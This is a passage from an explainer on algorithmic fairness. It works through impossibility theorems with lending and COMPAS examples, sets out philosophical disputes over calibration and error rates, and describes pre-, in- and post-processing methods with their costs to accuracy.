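In the lending example, suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and precision of 6/7 (85.7%). The middle factor in the equation is then 1/6. In group A, where 60% would repay, the false positive rate is 0.6/0.4 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 20%. In group B, where 40% would repay, it is 0.4/0.6 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 8.9%. The lender's actual rate in B is 10%, because its precision there is slightly lower. To raise that precision to 6/7, the lender would have to reject about seven of the 60 defaulters it now approves. It could not reach 6/7 precision in B with a false positive rate of 20%, because it would need to approve 180% of the people who would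 repay.

For COMPAS, the equation gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45% for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23% for white defendants, matching what ProPublica found. If the score had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been about 27%. Under those conditions, the difference in base rates made a gap of about 17 points unavoidable, compared with the actual gap of 21 points.

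The gap matters if a score leads to punishment. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical court that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Suppose the two sentences differ by a year and the court counts medium scores as high. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve, on average, about 11 weeks more than white defendants.

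The equation does allow an exception when precision is 100%, because the false positive rate is then zero in every group, whatever the base rates. For example, a lender that approved half of the people in each group who would repay, and nobody else, would have equal precision and equal error rates across groups without predicting perfectly. The exception no longer holds once a fairness rule also covers the people the lender refuses.

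### A theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. They combine calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

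The balance conditions correspond to equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs only averages, as a short version in Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, makes plain. Let r be the average score of people who would repay and d the average score of people who would default. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

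p = p × r + (1 − p) × d, and therefore d = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)

For the lender, d is 1.5 × (1 − r) in group A and 0.67 × (1 − r) in group B. If r is the same in both groups, d can be the same only if r is 1. In that case everyone who would repay scores 100% and everyone who would default scores 0%, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can also hold if p/(1 − p) is equal in the two groups, which means their base rates are equal. The lender could then satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, although this would not help it choose borrowers.

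The argument holds however the scores were produced. It applies to a loan officer's hunches, if the officer states them as probabilities, and to the weather forecaster in the previous section, whose calibrated forecasts treated the dry days in two cities differently.

Matsui Smola and Smola extend the result to demographic parity. In their version, each criterion must hold across the whole range of scores, so demographic parity means equal approval rates at every possible cut-off. If base rates differ, any two of the criteria can hold together only in very limited cases.

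| Criteria required together | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds and calibration | Only perfect predictions |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Demographic parity and calibration | None |

The conflict in the last row is the easiest to see. Calibrated scores average 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so the two groups can't have the same distribution of scores.

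### How much does it help to settle for "nearly"?

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The equation for d shows how near they must be. Without this approximate result, the impossibility might not matter much in practice, because few people would object to a gap of one percentage point.

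Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated, and people who would repay have an average score of 80% in group A and 70% in group B. The equation then fixes the average scores of people who would default at 30% and 20%, so the groups differ by 10 points in each class. The lender can remove the gap among repayers by replacing the scores of a random half of group A with the group's average of 60%. The scores remain calibrated, and repayers now average 70% in both groups, although nobody in group B has gained anything. But defaulters in group A now average 45%, so the gap among defaulters has grown from 10 points to 25.

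According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that even when fairness measures can be reconciled, doing so requires making predictions strictly worse for one group without improving them for any other.

Better predictions help more. With calibrated scores and equal average scores for repayers, the lender could reduce the gap among defaulters to five points if the repayers' average were 94%. An average of only 70% would also be enough if the base rates were 52% and 48% instead of 60% and 40%. This fits a 2023 empirical study of the theorem by Andrew Bell and colleagues. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) summarises the study as finding that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, and that more accurate models make this easier.

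Elzayn and Goldin turn the trade-off into an equation. They assume a yes-or-no outcome, two groups and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. Then

weighted gaps in average score + weighted miscalibration between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

The gaps are those among repayers and among defaulters. Miscalibration is the difference in repayment rates between members of A and B who have the same score. The mean squared error, which measures inaccuracy, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The last term is group A's share of all repayers minus its share of all defaulters, which is 60% − 40% = 0.2 for the lender. Repayers and defaulters each have a weight, which is larger when there are more people in that class and the two groups are more evenly mixed within it.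 For the lender, both weights are 0.12.

Before the repair above, the mean squared error is 0.12, so the right-hand side is 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024. The left-hand side is 0.12 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.024. After the repair, the scores are less accurate and both sides equal 0.030. Elzayn and Goldin call this total an unfairness budget. A repair that doesn't change accuracy can only move unfairness from one criterion to another, and a repair that reduces accuracy adds to the total. In their experiments on COMPAS data, standard fairness methods did both.

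Even if the lender allowed some miscalibration and spread its budget of 0.024 as evenly as possible, it could not get all three kinds of gap below about five points without a more accurate model. Whether five points is tolerable depends on what the scores are for.

"Total unfairness" is a misleading name for this quantity because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as Elzayn and Goldin themselves point out. A budget of zero therefore makes fairness possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group would repay. In A, the average score is 90% for repayers and 10% for defaulters, while in B the averages are 60% and 40%. The scores can be perfectly calibrated, and the budget is zero because the base rates are equal. Yet repayers in B score 30 points lower on average than repayers in A.

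### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

If no model can pass every fairness test, a regulator might settle for a list of compatible ones. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem shows that if two groups' data differ in some way, groups that pass every test on a finite list will still fail another test of the same kind, however long the list is. The theorem assumes that each test compares the average of some quantity between the groups, such as the share of people a model approves. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, it holds even if base rates are equal.

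Suppose an auditor checks that two groups have the same average income. Everyone in one group might earn $40,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000. Checking the spread of incomes would reveal this difference, but groups with the same average and spread can still differ in how many very high earners they contain. The proof treats the whole difference between the groups as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and each test as a direction in that space. The groups pass a test if the arrow is at right angles to the test's direction. If the arrow is at right angles to every test on the list, a new test pointing along the arrow will detect the difference.

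This is a strong reason to distrust certificates but a weaker reason to call every model unfair, because the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation. The failed test might concern something nobody minds, such as a slightly different spread of ages. The theorem also doesn't cover individual or causal definitions of fairness. The remaining difference can be small, too. On COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after two criteria were applied, although these were the mathematically best criteria rather than the familiar measures.

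A regulator who cares only about a limited family of differences can check them all. For example, if the family is every weighted sum of ten features, ten tests are enough.

### Is even one kind of equality out of reach?

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) examines a single criterion rather than the conflict between criteria. It considers the ratio between a model's average losses from mistakes in two groups, where a ratio of 1 means equality. Than identifies three sources of inequality, and the theorems behind them differ in strength.

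The most convincing source of conflict between the definitions is a task that is harder for one group than for another. The lender's present error rates are 20% for group A and 14% for group B. Suppose nobody could predict repayment in A more accurately, because people's fortunes are partly luck. Equal error rates then require at least 20% in both groups, so the overall rate has to rise from 17% to at least 20%. The theorem assumes only that losses are never negative and that some mistakes are unavoidable. Than's summary, "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", overstates the result, because error rates can still be equal if the overall rate is no better than the best achievable for the harder group.

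The same inequality holds if the limit on accuracy comes from the model instead of the world. If a lender's model uses features that describe salaried employees well but the self-employed badly, it will make more mistakes about the self-employed, however many records the lender collects. In this case, though, the lender can lower the minimum error rate by adding better features.

Than's remaining source is learning from a finite sample. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no prediction and a world in which a perfect rule exists. For any given learning method, it shows that the expected cost ratio in the worst such world is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1, which is perfect equality, also satisfies that bound, so the theorem doesn't establish Than's conclusion that no method can reliably avoid unequal performance. Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, using a bound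 on the model's overall error that grows with a chosen fairness threshold. But the error itself doesn't depend on that threshold, so the same bound holds with or without a fairness requirement. Small groups are harder to learn about, but these formulas don't establish that equality between groups is unattainable.

### What the lender can still choose

The theorems rule out only some combinations of criteria. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. The lender keeps the scores calibrated and equalizes the error rates when it turns scores into decisions, but precision then differs between the groups. Other researchers let a model pass some cases to a human. If the cases it keeps have equal base rates in both groups, the model's own decisions can meet all the criteria,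 but the theorem still applies to the combined decisions of the model and the human.

Both kinds of fairness can also hold when the outcome is an amount rather than a yes or no, even if the groups differ greatly and the predictions are far from perfect. In an example adapted from Elzayn and Goldin, a lender predicts what share of a loan each applicant will repay. The shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the lender knows only whether an applicant is in the upper or lower half, so it predicts 75% for the upper half and 25% for the lower. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the share repaid. Both kinds of fairness hold because the predictions are right on average for both groups, and people who repay the same share get the same prediction.

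For ordinary yes-or-no decisions, the lender has to give something up. Three of its options are these, with group A's figure before group B's.

| What the lender equalizes | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and precision | 56%, 37% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 8.9% | 85.7%, 85.7% |
| Both error rates | 56%, 44% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 85.7%, 72.7% |
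| Approval rate and precision | 38%, 38% | 53%, 80% | 15%, 10% | 84.2%, 84.2% |

The lender could equalize true positive rates and precision with a slightly better model for group B, but people who would default would still be more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Equalizing both error rates would mean lending to 60 more people in group B who would default, which would cost $240,000 at $4,000 each. If the lender equalized approval rates and precision, it would refuse 280 creditworthy people in group A instead of 120.

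## Which definition should give way when they conflict?

The lender's three options favour different people, and the theorems don't show whose claim is strongest. Some people think fairness requires calibrated scores and no other kind of statistical equality. Others give more weight to error rates, because they show who is harmed by mistakes. A third view is that the choice should depend on the kind of decision being made, and a fourth is that the lender should change more than its model.

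### Is calibration the only measure that matters?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the definitions on an imaginary case where prejudice is impossible. Forty people each receive a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. They are then randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

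In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 75% heads and 8 have coins labeled 12.5% heads. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 60% heads and 10 have coins labeled 40% heads. Suppose each group of coins lands heads at exactly the labeled rate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
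| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better. It still makes more mistakes in room B, because the coins there are closer to 50% and so harder to call. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't explain the gaps. Hedden's argument runs as follows:

1. If a condition is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm meets it.
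2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair.
3. The coin algorithm violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups.
4. Therefore none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

Precision, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, fails along with the error rates that ProPublica used to attack it. Hedden argues separately for calibration on the grounds that, without it, a score of 70% would mean different chances of repayment in groups A and B, which seems to treat people differently because of their group. Robert Long also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020).

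*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper that objects to Hedden's coin example. The label in that example describes each person's own coin, whereas a lender usually predicts what an applicant will do from the behaviour of similar people. If the lender's records describe group B poorly, its extra mistakes about that group may come from its failure to collect better information. Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, even though they don't amount to it.

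Calibration has its own difficulties. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't treat a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should differ. Calibration can also require a model to use group membership. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that among people with a COMPAS score of 7, less than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. If calibration and blindness to group membership conflict, Hedden would give up blindness.

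The coin argument shows that a gap in error rates does not prove that a prediction is unfair. It does not settle whether a decision based on that prediction is fair, which is what a refused applicant is complaining about.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes believing from acting. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making an innocent person pay damages. Hellman argues that calibration tells us what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do, which also depends on how we weigh each kind of mistake.

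A standard of proof can also be expressed as a ratio of mistakes. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries applied that standard to white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, they would plainly be discriminating. Hellman therefore compares each group's ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses). In ProPublica's data, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones. It looks as if missing a dangerous person counted as the worse mistake for Black defendants, and wrongly flagging a harmless one counted as the worse mistake for white defendants.

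Corbett-Davies and Goel object that this appearance can arise even when everyone faces the same standard. Suppose the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, which is either 90% or 50%, and approves everyone above 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| Applicants with a 50% chance | 100 | 150 |
| True positive rate | 90/140 = 64% | 45/120 = 38% |
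| False positive rate | 10/60 = 17% | 5/80 = 6% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Two applicants with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision. Yet people who would repay are much more likely to get a loan if they are in group A, and Hellman's ratio is nearly five times as high there. To raise group B's true positive rate to 64%, the lender would have to approve about 64 people with a 50% chance of repaying. About 32 of them would default. At $1,000 gained per repaid loan and $4,000 lost per default, the lender would lose about $96,000 on these loans on average.

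Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a lender applies one standard depends on how it treats people near the cut-off, but error rates also count people far from it. A group's false positive rate can improve when the authorities treat the group worse. Suppose a court detains 200 of 500 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a rate of 40%. Police then arrest 300 more Black people for minor drug offences, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all before trial. The rate falls to 200 of 800, or 25%, although nobody is better off.

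Worse predictions can also equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel took data from Broward County and gave groups of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. By the time Black and white defendants had the same false positive rate, the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random guesses.

Precision is also an unreliable measure of fairness. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied a common test for bias that compares how often decisions succeed in each group, such as how often approved borrowers repay. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the test could mislead in practice.

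Equalizing medical screening rates can harm both groups. In a later version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from a sample of about 15,000 American adults. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would be tested unnecessarily.

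Hellman accepts that unequal error ratios don't prove that a decision-maker used different standards, but argues that they give a reason to investigate why the base rates differ. The difference may come from bad data. In a 1976 case about drink-driving statistics, Justice William Brennan remarked that police might arrest reckless young men but chivalrously escort young women home.

The data may also be accurate because an earlier injustice had lasting effects. Suppose people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it adds to the harm from a wrong that someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

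Hedden and Hellman agree that unequal error rates can be a warning sign without being unfair in themselves. The remaining disagreement is about accurate predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is misleading to call a model unfair for accurately identifying an existing pattern, even if discrimination produced that pattern. Hellman thinks the history of discrimination gives a decision-maker a reason to hesitate before using the prediction.

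### Does the answer depend on the decision?

A false positive that jails a harmless person is much worse than one that gives somebody unnecessary help, which suggests that no fairness measure should take priority everywhere. Each guards against a particular harm, and how serious that harm is depends on what the decision does to people. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, show that statistical definitions of fairness are theoretically disconnected from definitions based on people's welfare, so an error rate alone can't show how much a mistake matters.

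The legal scholar Sandra Mayson suggests that courts respond to a high risk score with support instead of jail, according to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*. Unequal false positive rates would then matter less, because a person wrongly labelled high-risk would get help. But missing someone who needed help would matter more, which is a reason to equalize true positive rates.

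It also matters whether there is enough help for everyone who needs it. A health service that can afford to screen everyone above a cut-off gains nothing by denying tests to one group to match another. If a programme has only 100 places, however, giving one person a place means denying it to someone else, so the service has to choose between concentrating on the people most likely to need help and making help available more widely.

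A decision about one person can also affect others. Corbett-Davies and Goel generally favour a single cut-off, but they accept that a lender might use different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and that a university might do so because diversity benefits all its students.

Which definition should give way may depend most on why the base rates differ. In the original lending example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Suppose the figure for B is wrong because a debt collector failed to record a third of the group's repayments. The true rate is then 60% in both groups, and equal approval rates would probably make the lender's decisions more accurate. Now suppose the figure is right, and group B's rate is lower because employers discriminate against its members and leave them with less money. Equal approval rates would then mean more loans to people who can't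 repay them. The lender might still want to help, but loans that end in default could leave those borrowers worse off.

An operator could abuse this flexibility by choosing a measure that it already passes. A regulator could reduce the risk by making the operator choose before it sees the results and give evidence for its reasons. A lender that blames faulty records, for example, would have to show that they are faulty. Even then, the context won't always show which measure to use. Lending can be both a benefit and a burden, because a loan helps someone who repays it but can ruin someone who doesn't.

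### Should the lender change more than its model?

The theorems assume that a decision depends on predicting an outcome. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness". Green would first identify an inequality and the reforms that might reduce it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues similarly argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, not of the technical tools inside them. A judge may follow a risk score for some defendants and ignore it for others, so tests of the score alone can't establish whether the court is fair.

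Fazelpour argues against reading mathematical trade-offs as conflicts between values, partly because the numbers may measure the wrong thing. In the healthcare case described earlier, a model that found more of the sickest Black patients might have predicted costs less accurately, but it would have been fairer and more accurate about illness. Another reason is that a model is only one part of a decision, and its effects depend on the people who use it and on how they and their institutions change over time.

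The conflict remains if people replace the algorithm, because the theorems also cover human estimates. Critics of risk assessment cited the theorems in a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court about bail in Philadelphia, but judges would avoid the conflict only if they stopped basing decisions on predictions. Bernard Harcourt recommends this for punishment, which he thinks should depend only on what a person has done, but a lender can hardly ignore whether its borrowers will repay.

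The lender also has to decide applications long before anyone can reform wages or schools, and substantive fairness doesn't supply a cut-off for them. Its supporters value statistical measures only for helping to reduce inequality, so they would presumably choose whichever available option deepens it least. The lender could also ask applicants just below the cut-off for more evidence, such as rent receipts. If this makes its predictions more accurate, it will shrink what Elzayn and Goldin call the unfairness budget.

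With more time, the lender could change the terms of the decision. Suppose a public fund agrees to cover half the loss on each default. A default then costs the lender $2,000 instead of $4,000, and the break-even chance of repayment falls from 80% to 67%. Applicants in either group with a 70% chance of repaying can now get loans, without any change to the scores. But approval rates may still differ between the groups, and the lender still has to decide whether that difference is acceptable.

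Hedden also favours remedies outside the model. For example, a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality can charge people to drive at rush hour and cut taxes for low earners, rather than trying to achieve both goals through the charge. But if no separate reform is possible, Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it. The argument for calibration is therefore compatible with much of what the reformers want.

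### Who should choose, and what can they tell the losers?

Choosing a measure partly means choosing whose interests come first. A lender may care most about a score's accuracy, while a defendant worries about being wrongly labelled dangerous. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to a vendor or its engineers.

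Some researchers would have engineers make the scores as accurate as possible, and have the people responsible for the decisions express any preference for equality in how they use the scores. This would make the choice visible, though no easier. If a lender lowers the cut-off for one group, everyone can see what it has done and ask why. Voters and their representatives can make the choice for a public body, but it is less clear who has the authority to make it for a private company. Researchers have run experiments to find out which measures ordinary people consider fair, but those findings don't authorize a company to impose losses on anyone.

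Whoever chooses should be able to justify the choice to the people who lose by it. With one cut-off and calibrated scores, the lender can tell a refused applicant that nobody with a lower estimated chance of repaying got a loan. If it lowers the cut-off for group B, it can no longer say this to a refused applicant from group A. It might still have a good answer, such as evidence that its records underestimate group B, or a public decision to share the burden of repairing a past wrong. It isn't enough to tell the applicant that the groups' approval rates now match, because that doesn't explain why this person should be the one refused a loan.

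Some people also lose out under a single cut-off. In the example with 90% and 50% chances, the lender refuses 75 people in group B who would have repaid, because it can't distinguish them from the 75 who would have defaulted. The lender should be able to tell the applicants it refused what it did to find out more about them.

Benefits to other members of a group don't answer the complaints of the members who were treated unfairly. Hellman imagines an exam that gives many well-prepared men low grades. This helps unprepared men who never took the exam, since they now face less competition for jobs. Men as a group might even benefit overall, but the exam would be no fairer to the men who prepared for it.

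## How is a fairness rule built into a model, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Once the lender has chosen a fairness criterion, its engineers have to make the model meet it. They can change the records the model learns from (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing), or the trained model's decisions (post-processing).

### Before training: reweighting the records

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from records of biased decisions, which a model would learn to repeat. In their example, employers accept four of five male applicants and two of five female ones. One remedy is to change some of the labels, so that a few rejected women count as accepted and a few accepted men as rejected. Another, called reweighing or reweighting, keeps every label but makes some records count for more in training. As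 the software documentation of Holistic AI sets out, a record from group g with label y gets the weight

weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose the lender trains its model on data from 2,000 past borrowers who repaid at the same rates as the applicants in the lending example.

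| Past borrowers | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 600 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83 | 500 |
| Group A, defaulted | 400 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, repaid | 400 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, defaulted | 600 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83 | 500 |

In the weighted records, half of each group repays, so group membership no longer predicts repayment. The method works with any training procedure that accepts weights. Amsterdam later chose it for a welfare model. But the method only removes the overall link between group and repayment. If the people who repaid in group A earned more than those who repaid in group B, a model that uses income will still favour group A. The weights also distort the scores if the original records were right, because the model learns from data in which group B repays more often than it really does.

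### During training: charging for unfairness

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep the gaps between groups within set limits. Their method is a game between a learner, which trains models, and an auditor, which puts a price on each kind of violation. (Both are parts of the same program.) The learner tries to minimize the following total, and the auditor tries to maximize it:

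error rate + sum of (price × amount by which the model exceeds the limit)

If the lender wants demographic parity, the game goes like this:

1. The prices start out balanced, so the learner trains the most accurate model it can.
2. The auditor compares the approval rates. If group A's is too high, it adds a surcharge for approving anyone in A and a discount for approving anyone in B.
3. The learner trains a new model, counting these charges as part of the cost of each decision.
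4. The auditor checks again and raises the price of whatever violations remain. The prices grow exponentially with the violations so far, up to a fixed total.
5. The game stops when neither side could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy. The result is a mixture of all the models trained along the way, and the computer picks one at random for each applicant.

Suppose every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and the surcharge and discount have reached 0.2. Approving an applicant in group A whose chance of repaying is p then carries an average penalty of (1 − p) + 0.2, while refusing carries an average penalty of p. Approval has the lower penalty only if p is above 60%. The same calculation gives a cut-off of 40% for group B. Without the surcharge and discount, the cut-off would be 50% for everyone, so adding them works like setting a separate cut-off for each group.

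The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, because the learner can spread the charges over other features. If nine in ten people with a certain profile belong to group A, the average charge for approving that profile is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the cut-off becomes 58%. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained under a constraint ended up with different cut-offs for different groups without access to the protected characteristic.

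The game can enforce demographic parity or equalized odds but not equal precision or calibration. Those criteria compare people who got the same decision or score, and who those people are changes whenever the learner trains a new model. A lender that does not want to choose between models at random can instead try many fixed surcharges and keep the single model it likes best. This is easy with two groups, but with four groups the search for equalized odds has six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider impractical. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to decisions with more than two possible outcomes.

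### After training: adjusting the decisions

Post-processing suits a lender that bought its model from a vendor and can't retrain it. The version by Hardt and colleagues needs only the model's decision or score and the applicant's group.

The lender's model has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. To equalize the odds without better information about group A, the lender can raise group B's rate to 20%. It ignores the model for a randomly chosen share q of group B and approves those people by lottery with probability w. The two rates determine q and w:

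- True positive rate: (1 − q) × 80% + q × w = 80%, so w = 80%.
- False positive rate: (1 − q) × 10% + q × 80% = 20%, so q = 1/7.

The lender therefore ignores the score of one applicant in seven and gives each of those people an 80% chance of a loan.

| Group B | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides (857 people) | 274 of 343 | 51 of 514 |
| Lottery decides (143 people) | 46 of 57 | 69 of 86 |
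| Total | 320 of 400 (80%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |

Both groups now have the same error rates, but precision in group B falls to 72.7% and overall accuracy falls from 83% to 80%. The 60 extra defaults cost $240,000, which is all the profit the lender expected to make on these 2,000 applicants.

The lottery also changes which creditworthy people get loans. The lender refuses about nine whom the model would have approved and approves about nine whom the model would have refused. The only true reason it can give the first nine is that they lost a draw.

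For any other set of numbers, Hardt and colleagues find the adjustment that loses the least accuracy by solving a linear program with four unknowns. These are each group's chances of approval after the model says yes and after it says no. For group A the chances are 100% and 0%, and for group B they are 97% and 11%. A lender that has scores as well as decisions can usually do better. With scores, equal opportunity needs one cut-off per group and no lottery. Equalized odds may still need two cut-offs in a group, with a lottery for the people between them, and the error rates can be no better than those of the group that is hardest to predict.

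Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. They see an advantage in the lender bearing this cost, because the lender can reduce it by gathering better information about the groups it predicts badly, which refused applicants can't do.

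### Levelling down

The lottery equalizes the groups by making the predictions for group B as poor as those for group A. Nobody in group A is better off, and no more of group B's creditworthy applicants get loans. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from philosophical debates about equality.

A system that predicts who will get lung cancer might miss more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can set it to flag more Black patients as high-risk, which also produces more false alarms. If a gap remains when the hospital can't accept any more false alarms, it can close the gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

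Fairness methods can make results worse for the better-off group because most criteria require the groups' rates to match without specifying what the rates should be. Engineers then choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change borderline decisions in both groups, in favour of one and against the other. Raising only the lower rate would mean overturning less borderline decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-off group. Developers can easily miss this, because the usual reports give the gap between the groups but not each group's rate.

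Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for every group. If the limit on false positive rates were 20%, for example, the lender's original model would pass, and the lender would have no reason to hold a lottery. If it also wanted equality, it could look for better information about group A. Bringing that group's false positive rate down to 10% would raise overall accuracy to 85%.

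Earlier studies of image and language models found a worse form of levelling down, in which methods lowered performance for the better-off group, or for every group, without helping the worst-off. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same happens with tabular records like a lender's. They applied eight methods, including reweighting and Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, to 44 tasks such as predicting credit risk and reoffending. The disadvantaged groups gained, but mostly at the expense of the others. Depending on the method, the rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount for disadvantaged groups in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and fell by a large amount for advantaged groups in 31.3% to 62.5%.

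Chen and colleagues then applied the most advanced method to the disadvantaged groups only. Those groups kept their gains, the others lost nothing, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The overall rate of favourable decisions was about one percentage point higher. A lender with money to spare could do this, but a programme with a fixed number of places could not, because giving a place to one person means denying it to someone else.

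### The frontier between fairness and accuracy

For each size of gap between groups, some model is the most accurate possible. Plotted on a graph, these models form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A lender whose model is on the frontier can't improve either fairness or accuracy without reducing the other.

A fairness constraint can't raise the highest accuracy the lender can reach on a given set of labels, because it only rules out models the lender could otherwise use. If the most accurate model already satisfies the constraint, the lender loses no accuracy. Otherwise, the lender has to use another model, which is at best equally accurate.

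A fairness method can improve accuracy only if the original model was below the frontier. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) reports that fairness methods improved both fairness and accuracy compared with traditional models. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that some constrained models were more accurate on new data than unconstrained ones. Such gains are possible because training rarely finds the best possible model, and a constrained method may find a better one for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Agarwal and colleagues' game, for instance, takes about ten times as long to run as ordinary training because it trains many models.

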